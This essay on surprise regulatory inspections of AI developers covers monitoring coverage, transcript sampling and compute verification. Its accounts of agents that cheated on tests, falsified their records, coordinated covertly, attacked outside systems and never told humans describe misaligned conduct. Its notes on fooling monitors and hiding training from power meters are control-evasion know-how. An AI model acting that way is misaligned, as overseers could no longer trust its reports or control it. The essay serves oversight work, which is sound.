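In June 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning that inspectors were in the building. The inspectors noticed the deletion and recovered the messages. The fine was about 0.15% of the company's annual turnover, after a 50% reduction for cooperation. Companies in various industries have also broken seals, reopened blocked accounts and locked office computers remotely while officials were inside. Inspectors at an AI developer should expect that someone may try to obstruct them, even if management has ordered full cooperation.

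A fine of 0.15% might not deter a developer that was hiding something serious enough to delay a product launch. The AI Office can impose a much larger fine, up to 3% of turnover, on a company that fails to comply with its inspection measures.

On 3 February 2026, French police searched the Paris offices of the social network X, which had been part of Elon Musk's xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since the previous year. This was the closest thing yet to a raid on a frontier developer, but it was a criminal search, not a safety inspection. Prosecutors had opened their investigation in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of X's recommendation algorithm, and later extended it to posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust and to sexual deepfakes made with Grok. The suspected offences included complicity in distributing sexual images of children.

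In July 2025 X had refused to give the prosecutors its algorithm and real-time data on users' posts. The announcement of the search listed the suspected offences but not the records police hoped to find. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political. French law allows police to use a computer on the premises to open data stored elsewhere, subject to international agreements if the data are abroad. So a local office with few engineers can still be worth searching if somebody there has access to the right systems.

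### The first hours

Suppose a developer needs three hours to switch on monitoring for a neglected group of agents and adjust the settings to match. The inspectors spend 30 minutes at reception, 45 minutes waiting for lawyers, two hours getting laptops and 90 minutes getting accounts. They see their first record after four and three-quarter hours, and by then the company has fixed the problem. Unless the old settings left a trace, an announced inspection would have found just as much.

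**Proof of authority.** The inspectors show identification, the inspection order and any warrant. A careful developer will want to check these, because someone trying to steal model weights could pose as an inspector. The company's security officer should have a telephone number, agreed in advance, to confirm the team's identity in a few minutes. Outside counsel can take longer to arrive, but the Commission accepts only a short wait for them in competition raids, and an AI inspection needs a similar limit. During any delay at the front desk, one message in the company's chat system can alert all the engineers, so inspectors should get any court approval before they arrive.

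**Badges and devices.** Visitors normally need an escort, a badge and a company laptop that the security team has set up. Preparing several laptops could easily take a morning, and IT staff would learn from the request that inspectors have arrived. Inspectors should bring laptops the developer has already approved. Some can then deal with badges while others go straight to the engineers who run the logging system, much as the drug inspectors at Ranbaxy went straight to the laboratory.

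Inspectors should hand over **an order to preserve records** together with their proof of authority. The order has to cover automatic deletion, disappearing messages and any AI agents that can delete files. The AI Office can already require a company to keep data and documents. If the order comes an hour late, routine deletion could destroy evidence in the meantime. Staff will also learn from the order exactly which records matter, so ideally a copy of the most important logs should already be out of their reach.

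**Read-only accounts** let inspectors open records but not change them, which protects the inspectors from accusations of tampering. While the inspectors wait for an account, an administrator could move a project where the account can't reach it, or give the account narrower permissions than they asked for. The inspectors should request that day's history of permission changes and compare the records the account can open with those a senior engineer can open.

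Copying all the logs during the visit would take too long. At 10 gigabits a second, 50 terabytes of transcripts would take about 11 hours. Inspectors should start with small files that are easy to change, including the monitoring settings, records of deletions and the past week's alarms. For the rest, they can calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. They can then copy the files over the following days and check them against the hashes. This check cannot detect logs that were already false or altered when the hashes were calculated.

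Inspectors should ask for a list of staff as soon as they arrive. If they wait until the afternoon, managers would have time to speak to people or send them home. The list should come from the system that controls logins, because managers could leave an awkward colleague off a list they wrote themselves. It should include contractors and show who was working that day, who runs the monitors and who can delete records.

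If the company refuses any of these steps, the inspectors should record the time and the reason given. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide would be better off refusing entry.

### Developers' objections

Developers have good reason to worry about theft. Intruders have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. An inspection could also expose training methods that are very valuable to competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators on site may see such information by accident, particularly in internal messages that mix safety with business strategy.

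But inspectors need hardly any of this in the first hours. They can check which agents had monitoring without accessing the weights, and a hash of the weights file is enough to identify the model for later tests. More sensitive material can stay on the company's premises, where inspectors read it on supervised machines. Brundage and colleagues also suggest splitting the work among auditors so that no one person sees everything. Software can also let an evaluator run a test without seeing the data or revealing the test to the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

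These measures make theft less likely but can also help a company hide things. A supervisor who watches the screen will know what the inspectors are looking for and can warn colleagues. It would be better if the supervisor controlled what leaves the room but could not see the searches, in line with the Commission's power to switch off a developer's logging.

Developers may also say that they would have to pause a large training run. If a run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a six-hour pause would waste $1.2 million of computing. But inspectors can read logs without a pause, and they can test a saved checkpoint on other chips while the run continues. Charnock and colleagues note that such tests can run in parallel with training and are fairly cheap to arrange. A pause would make sense only if the run seemed dangerous or illegal, and it should then require a separate decision by someone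 with the authority to order it.

Live attacks on the monitoring system are more disruptive because they can set off false alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out the alarms. In a surprise test, though, the labels would show staff which alarms were part of the test and could be ignored. Inspectors could give the labels to one senior security officer, or leave live attacks to the resident evaluators and use the surprise visit to examine past alarms.

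The need to vet inspectors is the hardest objection to answer on the day of an inspection. A developer cannot reasonably give a stranger access to unreleased models, and background checks can take weeks. If the checks begin when the inspectors arrive, the inspection will have stopped being a surprise long before the inspectors see anything.

### Clearance and access arranged in advance

Inspectors can avoid this delay if the developer clears a pool of, say, 30 people each year, long before anyone picks an inspection date. The developer could object to any of them at that stage, for instance because of a recent job with a competitor, but not when four of them arrive for an inspection. The inspectors would already have signed confidentiality agreements and learned how the company's systems work.

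International nuclear inspections use a similar arrangement. States approve the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in advance. Those that have signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement giving the agency wider access, also grant the inspectors visas valid for at least a year. During a visit to a nuclear site, the agency can then ask to see a particular building with two hours' notice, and sometimes less.

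In the EU, the Commission may keep a standing list of independent experts for its model evaluations and appoint people from it without a new selection procedure. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the people who know the systems best, including evaluators who work inside a developer under contract. Developers may also raise concerns about the experts appointed to evaluate their models. If the same procedure applied to surprise visits, it would give developers advance notice.

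The developer could also set up inspectors' access in advance by creating dormant read-only accounts and continuously copying its most important logs to storage where its own staff cannot alter or delete them. Inspectors could then secure the evidence remotely before they reach the building. The AI Office's powers already include remote inspections, so in some cases nobody would need to travel.

This arrangement creates a security risk, because a thief who gained access to the account could use it at any time. The developer could require two inspectors to activate it together, limit it to approved laptops and block it from accessing the weights. Its security team would still want an immediate alert whenever someone used the account, and that alert would reveal the inspection. To avoid this, the account could run automatic searches every night so that a real inspection looks like routine traffic.

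Standing access is the best answer to the objections about vetting and delay, but it covers only the systems the developer has connected. Inspectors still need to visit the office occasionally, at times the developer does not choose, to check for unconnected systems.

### Why surprise sits at the highest level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and only the highest includes short-notice inspections of facilities and regular unannounced visits. At the lowest level, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At the second, they gather their own evidence over several months but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At the third, they would catch most concealment, as long as the monitoring equipment itself was sound. The highest level is for a company that might exploit any opportunity to cheat, possibly in breach of an international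 treaty. It makes sense to include surprise inspections at this level because they are most valuable against such a company.

Brundage and colleagues called this level infeasible in January 2026 because auditors would also need tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure, several independent teams, and hardware that can prove what it has been computing. They estimated that audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, and that this level might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. The hardware may take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread.

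Surprise visits need none of this hardware, and clothing brands have sent auditors on them for decades. A developer could therefore allow them now as part of a less demanding audit. Inspectors might catch an unmonitored agent or a backdated approval, but they could not rule out that a determined company had hidden something.

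## Checking how models are used inside the company

Once inspectors can read a developer's records, they can check how it uses its own models. They should ask which models are running, which people and systems may use each one, what permissions the agents have, how much of the agents' work the monitors cover, what staff did about recent alarms, and what the incident log contains. Outsiders who spent weeks on such questions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 found serious weaknesses, including several the companies did not know about.

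### What to ask for

The list of models has to include research prototypes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. One of the Anthropic models that broke into outside systems during testing was also an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A product team's list would probably omit both. Inspectors can compare the developer's list with the models loaded on its servers. They can also ask for the review that preceded each model's internal use, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a process for such reviews.

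An inspector checking permissions needs to know what an agent's account can open today, which may be more than company policy allows. The most useful step is to compare the list of agents that can reach sensitive systems with the list of unmonitored agents. Any agent on both lists deserves immediate attention. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed one such case, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists as unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

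A developer's figure for how much it monitors depends on what it counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts its unmonitored share below 0.1%, but METR estimated that monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. METR's estimate concerns the monitoring system through 21 July, when OpenAI was still expanding it, so the two figures may refer to different periods or kinds of traffic. An inspector should ask how many sessions went through each route by which a person or program can reach a model, and how many of those sessions a monitor checked.

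These two numbers would have exposed a large gap at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The same fault stopped flagged traffic from being recorded, so an inspector who asked for the alarms from those platforms would have received an empty list and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. A count of 133 million exchanges with no filter results would have been much harder to misread.

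Inspectors can draw 20 alarms at random from the past month and follow each one from the monitor to the person who closed it. This doesn't test for misbehaviour that never set off an alarm. OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in ordinary traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Inspectors could add harmless test transcripts that imitate misbehaviour and count how many reach a human reader. Counting how many the first monitor flags is not enough, because later filters may discard them.

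The incident log is the easiest of these records to leave incomplete. Inspectors should therefore look for incidents in other records first, such as security tickets and repair records, and check whether each one also appears in the log.

### What could change before the inspectors see it

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company with competent engineers and something to hide.

| Record or practice | Time needed to hide a problem | What might still reveal it |
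|---|---|---|
| Models running | Minutes, to shut one down | Server usage and old transcripts |
| Access lists and agent permissions | Minutes | The history of permission changes |
| Monitoring settings | Minutes to hours | Past sessions that no monitor checked |
| Incident log | Hours, to add or reword entries | Tickets and messages from the time |
| Backlog of unread alarms | Days | The dates on which staff opened and closed them |
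| Working habits, such as closing alarms unread | Weeks | Months of dated records |

Inspectors need surprise least when they are checking staff habits. If staff normally take nine days to open an alarm, a week's notice lets them clear the backlog and answer every new alarm within an hour. But if nobody can alter the recorded dates, an inspector could see that response times fell from nine days to one hour just after the company received notice, which an unannounced visit would not have revealed.

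### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the longest published account of outsiders reading a developer's internal transcripts. It concerns ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model has to break into a program through one particular flaw. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

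OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July one of them set up a message board inside shared internal software, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to hundreds of others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how OpenAI scored the tests. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

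OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and invited the investigators for two days at the end of the month. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with all 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On a second visit, in early August, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators for a third visit and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents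 that had used the board. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent but not to the action. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Most of the rest was missing because an agent's environment had restarted or a transcript had broken off early.

The investigators also found the falsified records only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. A more specific search found at least 96 transcripts in which some of the recorded actions or results were false. All the cases were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsifications.

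A one-day surprise visit at the end of July would have confirmed that the attack happened and shown roughly how the agents worked together. The inspectors would have left with a small selection of transcripts, without knowing how much was missing. OpenAI could not have used advance notice to hide the attack, because it had already announced it. Extra time helped the outsiders because the company needed it to assemble the larger dataset. A surprise visit during the attack would probably have missed it, unless someone had thought to look for messages in software built for another purpose.

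The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data while making one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. An inspector would do better to use a model from a different developer. The inspector could not send one company's transcripts to a competitor, but could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the inspected company's premises. It would probably make more mistakes than the best closed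 models.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about a period that ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that investigators of such incidents should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason for that worry.

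### Weaknesses in the monitoring

During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March, its researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and tried to defeat some of the monitors. This revealed that monitoring missed subagents entirely. A one-day visitor could perhaps have found the same gap by picking a recent job that used subagents and asking for the monitor's record of each one. If Anthropic had known about the gap and wanted to hide it, it could probably have extended monitoring to new jobs with a week's notice, but the old jobs would still have lacked records. The flaw involving disguised traffic would probably have taken far longer than a day to find.

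METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The best current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool monitors undetected. This depends on monitors reading the reasoning, which an inspector can check in a day by asking, for each type of job, whether they do.

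In early July, OpenAI's monitors were not switched on for the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. That gap may be the most valuable thing a one-day inspector could have found at either company this year. With notice, OpenAI could have switched the monitors on before the visit, and an inspector who looked only at current settings would have missed the gap.

A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee examined OpenAI's monitoring more broadly from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They tried to estimate what fraction of agent activity the monitors covered, and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitors. They found several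 new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

A single day would not have been enough to produce that estimate. Even after three weeks, the estimated monitored share ranged from 75% to 94%, so between 6% and 25% could have been unmonitored. An inspector arriving unannounced could have found one unmonitored group of agents but would not have known whether there were others.

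METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested their most capable internal models and received non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

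The company would by definition not know about a rogue deployment, so it would make no difference whether the inspectors gave notice. During a visit, they can ask the company to start looking for one by listing every running agent and the person responsible for each. This might take more than a day at a large company, but a growing number of agents without an owner would itself be worth reporting.

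The easiest discovery required no visit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report for METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. A surprise inspector could have obtained the same examples in an hour by asking for the internal report. However, Anthropic had written them down and gave them to METR voluntarily, so it probably would not have hidden them if given notice of an inspection.

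### Faults the company has not noticed

Inspectors who give notice may sometimes learn about more faults, because the company has to search its own records to prepare. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins by its models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a fourth, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR.

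If inspectors had arrived unannounced on 31 July and asked for every known break-in, Anthropic could have answered "three" in good faith. The request from METR gave it a reason to gather the missing transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan first flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

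The eleven-month gap in the contractor filters was also an oversight. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Announced and unannounced inspections would have been equally likely to find it, provided that the inspectors asked for the right counts.

An inspection can combine the two approaches. The inspectors arrive without warning and secure the records, then give the company several weeks to search them and report what it finds. Because the company can no longer remove anything without leaving a trace, the extra time gives it little except a chance to find its own mistakes. The inspectors can then search part of the same material themselves. If they find a serious incident that the company left out, they should check whether staff had discussed it before the visit, because that would show whether the company hid the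 incident or didn't know about it.

### How many transcripts to read

Suppose that agents misbehave in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. An inspector who reads one random transcript has a 99.9% chance of missing the behaviour. The chance of missing it in *n* random transcripts is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the inspector needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000.

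Dividing three by the rate gives a good approximation, assuming the inspector recognises every case. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the number doubles to about 6,000.

Reading 3,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or about eight working days for a team of four. AI can read them faster, but the Hugging Face investigators spent roughly $300 per transcript, which would come to about $900,000 for 3,000. Ordinary sessions should be much cheaper to review, because the Hugging Face transcripts were unusually long and the investigators searched them many times.

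Serious incidents can be far rarer than 1 in 1,000. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic's first search found 6 affected runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. An inspector drawing at random from those runs would have needed to read about 55,000, nearly 40% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding an affected one.

Random sampling from all sessions is a poor way to look for rare and dangerous behaviour. If cybersecurity tests make up 1 in 1,000 sessions, a random sample of 3,000 would contain only about three of them. The inspector could instead read 300 transcripts from those tests, which gives a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them. Some transcripts should still be drawn at random from all sessions, because the riskiest group of sessions may be one that neither the inspector nor the company has thought of.

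Sampling the logs cannot reveal sessions that are missing from them, so inspectors should first repeat the completeness test from the Hugging Face investigation. They could draw 100 events from a system the monitoring team does not control, such as changes agents made to the company's code, and look for the session behind each one. If they find all 100 sessions, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of such events lack a transcript. This test could fit into a one-day visit. If they find only 30, reading 3,000 transcripts would be a waste of time until the company explained where the other 70 were.

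A complete log can still contain false entries, as the Hugging Face transcripts did. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI does as security-critical infrastructure, because models are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An inspector can compare a few transcripts with records that the agent could not alter, such as network logs stored on another system.

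### Faults in the model itself

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins by Claude models to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An inspector could have found the security failure by checking whether a supposedly closed test environment was connected to the internet. The other two faults can be detected only from the models' behavior, whether or not the company has notice of the inspection.

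The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a cybersecurity exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its standard practice. At that rate, 13 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. But the result depended on the task and the internet access, so an unannounced inspector who ran the model on harmless office work might have seen nothing wrong in a thousand runs.

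Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Surprising the staff does not change this, because the model responds only to the text and tools it is given. Transcripts of real work avoid most of this problem, but they show only situations that have already come up. To test other situations, inspectors can copy the files, tools and instructions from a real job and change one detail, such as giving the agent access to a password it doesn't need. Doing this safely requires a sealed environment, and building one that a capable model will mistake for a real one could easily take longer than the visit.

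Surprise makes it harder for a company that knows its model misbehaves to give inspectors a better-behaved version to test. With a few days' notice, engineers could prepare a substitute or add instructions telling the model to be careful. If inspectors secure the hash of the weights and the model's standing instructions in the first hour, they can check later that they are testing the same model the staff use. They can then take as long as they need to test it.

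## Checking training runs and computing power

Tests can show inspectors how a model behaves, but not how the company trained it or whether the company is training another, undisclosed model. To find that out, inspectors have to examine how the company has used its computers. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on companies' own figures for how much computing they used, and that none had an independent technical way to check those figures.

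### What a training run leaves behind

Developers use a program called a scheduler to divide their chips among jobs. Its log lists when each job started and stopped and which chips it used. Developers save checkpoints during a run and usually keep the code, a list of the training data and the results of any tests. A utility meters the electricity, and a cloud provider bills developers for any chips they rent.

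The times below are estimates of how long a skilled engineer would need to alter the developer's own copy.

| Record | Time to alter it | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Seconds to rename a job; hours to rewrite past entries | The cloud provider, if the developer rents the chips |
| Checkpoints | Minutes to delete; weeks to replace with convincing ones | Usually nobody |
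| Code versions | Hours | Engineers' laptops; the company that hosts the code |
| Data lists | Hours | Companies that sold or labelled the data |
| Test results | Minutes | Outside evaluators, for tests they ran |
| Electricity readings | Minutes | The utility |
| Cloud bills | Hours | The provider; the developer's bank has the payments |

The most detailed records tend to be the easiest to change. A cloud bill is hard to forge because the provider has its own copy, but it may show only that the developer rented 5,000 chips in March, not what the developer did with them.

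Inspectors should collect the utility's and cloud provider's copies of the records before the visit, provided that both agree not to tell the developer. The developer would then have to declare its training runs without knowing which figures the inspectors already had. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records as usable today, but they cover only one provider at a time and leave out computers that the developer owns.

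### Reconciling the records

The AI equivalent of a factory's double books is a declared list of training runs that doesn't match the machines' actual use. Factory auditors can check a wage book against production. If a factory shipped 10,000 shirts in a week and each takes half an hour to sew, the sewing took about 5,000 hours. A wage book showing 3,500 hours is either false or leaves out people who worked somewhere else.

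Inspectors can also check whether the work a developer declares accounts for its available chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the developer declares 58 million for training runs, 8 million for customer work, and 2 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 4 million unexplained. A hidden run on 5% of the chips for the whole month would use 3.6 million, so the unexplained hours would be enough to cover it.

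The gap could also have an innocent explanation, since some developers don't track their computing closely. But a dishonest developer would make the totals match, perhaps by labeling the hidden run as work for customers. Inspectors can check that label against what customers paid for.

A developer could also exaggerate how long the declared runs took, which is harder to catch. Chips never reach their full rated speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of that speed they reach is called their utilisation. If a declared run achieved 42% utilisation and the developer claims 40%, the developer hides almost 5% of the claimed machine time.

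Inspectors on a surprise visit can check more directly, by picking chips at random and finding out what each one is running. If a hidden run occupies 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would have to look at the code, because a job's label may be false. With an hour's notice, the developer could save a checkpoint, stop the run and resume it after the visit. Even then, the electricity readings might show a drop just after the developer learned of the visit.

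### How big a hidden run would have to be

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to report each customer's computing:

operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶

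That is just above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A run like this would occupy the whole cluster for a month, so anyone who could see the scheduler would notice it.

On 5% of the cluster, the same run would take 600 days. Inspectors who came every three months would have about six chances to catch it in progress. If the developer instead rented 5,000 chips elsewhere at $2 an hour each, it would have to conceal about $144 million in payments. An undeclared run of this size is therefore difficult to hide from inspectors who can see the accounts. Splitting the work among several providers would make the run easier to hide, which is why *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers share information.

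Smaller runs are much easier to hide and may matter just as much. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which the 5,000 chips would reach in 58 days. Reinforcement learning can need far less computing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 512 chips about 198 hours. It would take 5,000 similar chips less than a day. Leading developers now use much more computing for reinforcement learning, but a short run can still change how an existing model behaves.

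Research experiments can be smaller still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the technical innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their inventors had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations. The 100,000-chip cluster could perform that many in 25 seconds. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

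Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer would usually have to test a secret discovery in a bigger run before benefiting much from it. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing that run.

### What needs verifying

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework adapted from nuclear inspections to divide verification into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared machines did anything else, and whether there are undeclared machines. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so answering the other three well doesn't make up for that weakness.

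Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that could each answer all four questions. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider these human layers the most readily available, though it is unclear how well they would work. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

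Security features inside chips could reveal the most about what the chips compute, but faults in these features are hard to fix after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. The verification layers also target projects that use thousands of chips for months, so most of the layers could miss an experiment on a few dozen chips.

### Re-running part of the work

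*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses checking declared training runs by partly repeating them. The developer hands over its checkpoints, its code and the data it used between one checkpoint and the next. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. If they match, the developer probably did that part of the work as declared. The verifier also learns how long the work takes, which would help to expose false utilisation figures.

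Suppose a 30-day run has 1,000 checkpoints, one every 43 minutes, and the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals between them. Rerunning 60 randomly chosen intervals would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval, but it would take nearly two days on a cluster as large as the original. More frequent checkpoints would make each test shorter, but the developer would have to store many more large files.

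The re-run may not match the original exactly even if the developer was honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these small differences can grow. *OVIG* (2026) allows for this by accepting differences within a measured range, but a wider range makes cheating easier. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that researchers have shown a cheat can construct training records that pass an early version of the re-running test with less work than honest training takes.

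*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional re-runs with quick measurements of how the model behaves during training. The method can also show whether a particular piece of data was used to train a model, which would matter if a rule banned certain biological data. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

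The verifier would also need a data centre that both sides trust, since the developer would be handing over its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart say this would be very difficult to arrange between rival countries. A regulator inspecting a domestic company could perhaps supervise the test on the company's own machines, though this would be somewhat less secure.

### Measuring electricity

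Inspectors could instead try to work out how much computing took place from the electricity the chips used:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A developer can hide computation from an energy meter because it controls the energy used per operation, which depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and the values of the numbers. Suppose a declared job could need anywhere from 80 to 120 units of energy. A developer that runs it with 80 can use the other 40 for a hidden job, and the meter reading will look normal.

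Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work a developer could hide from a power meter on Nvidia's A100 chips. One schedule hid at least 41% of the machine's full capacity. With extra restrictions on the developer, including re-runs of the declared work, the most that could be hidden fell to about 6%. If the same limit applied to a 100,000-chip cluster, the developer could still hide enough computing to reach 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half months. A hidden run on 5% of the chips at 40% utilisation would use only 2% of the cluster's full capacity.

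Inspectors may learn more from the pattern of electricity use than from the total. About once a second, the chips in a large training run switch together from computing to exchanging results, which uses less power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale experiments, training with the disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing.

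These results would be most useful at a data centre that is supposed to be serving customers but is secretly training a large model. A frontier developer trains models all the time. Several small background training runs also counted as normal in the simulated data centre, so a hidden run on 5% of the chips probably wouldn't stand out.

A sensor on each chip can do better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into one chip during permitted work, then flagged anything that differed. This method detected all 188 complete bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds. But it depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one type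 of hidden training. A developer could exploit this weakness by running training while the reference recordings are made.

| Method | State of development | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Usable now | Misses undeclared sites |
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Leave out chips the developer owns |
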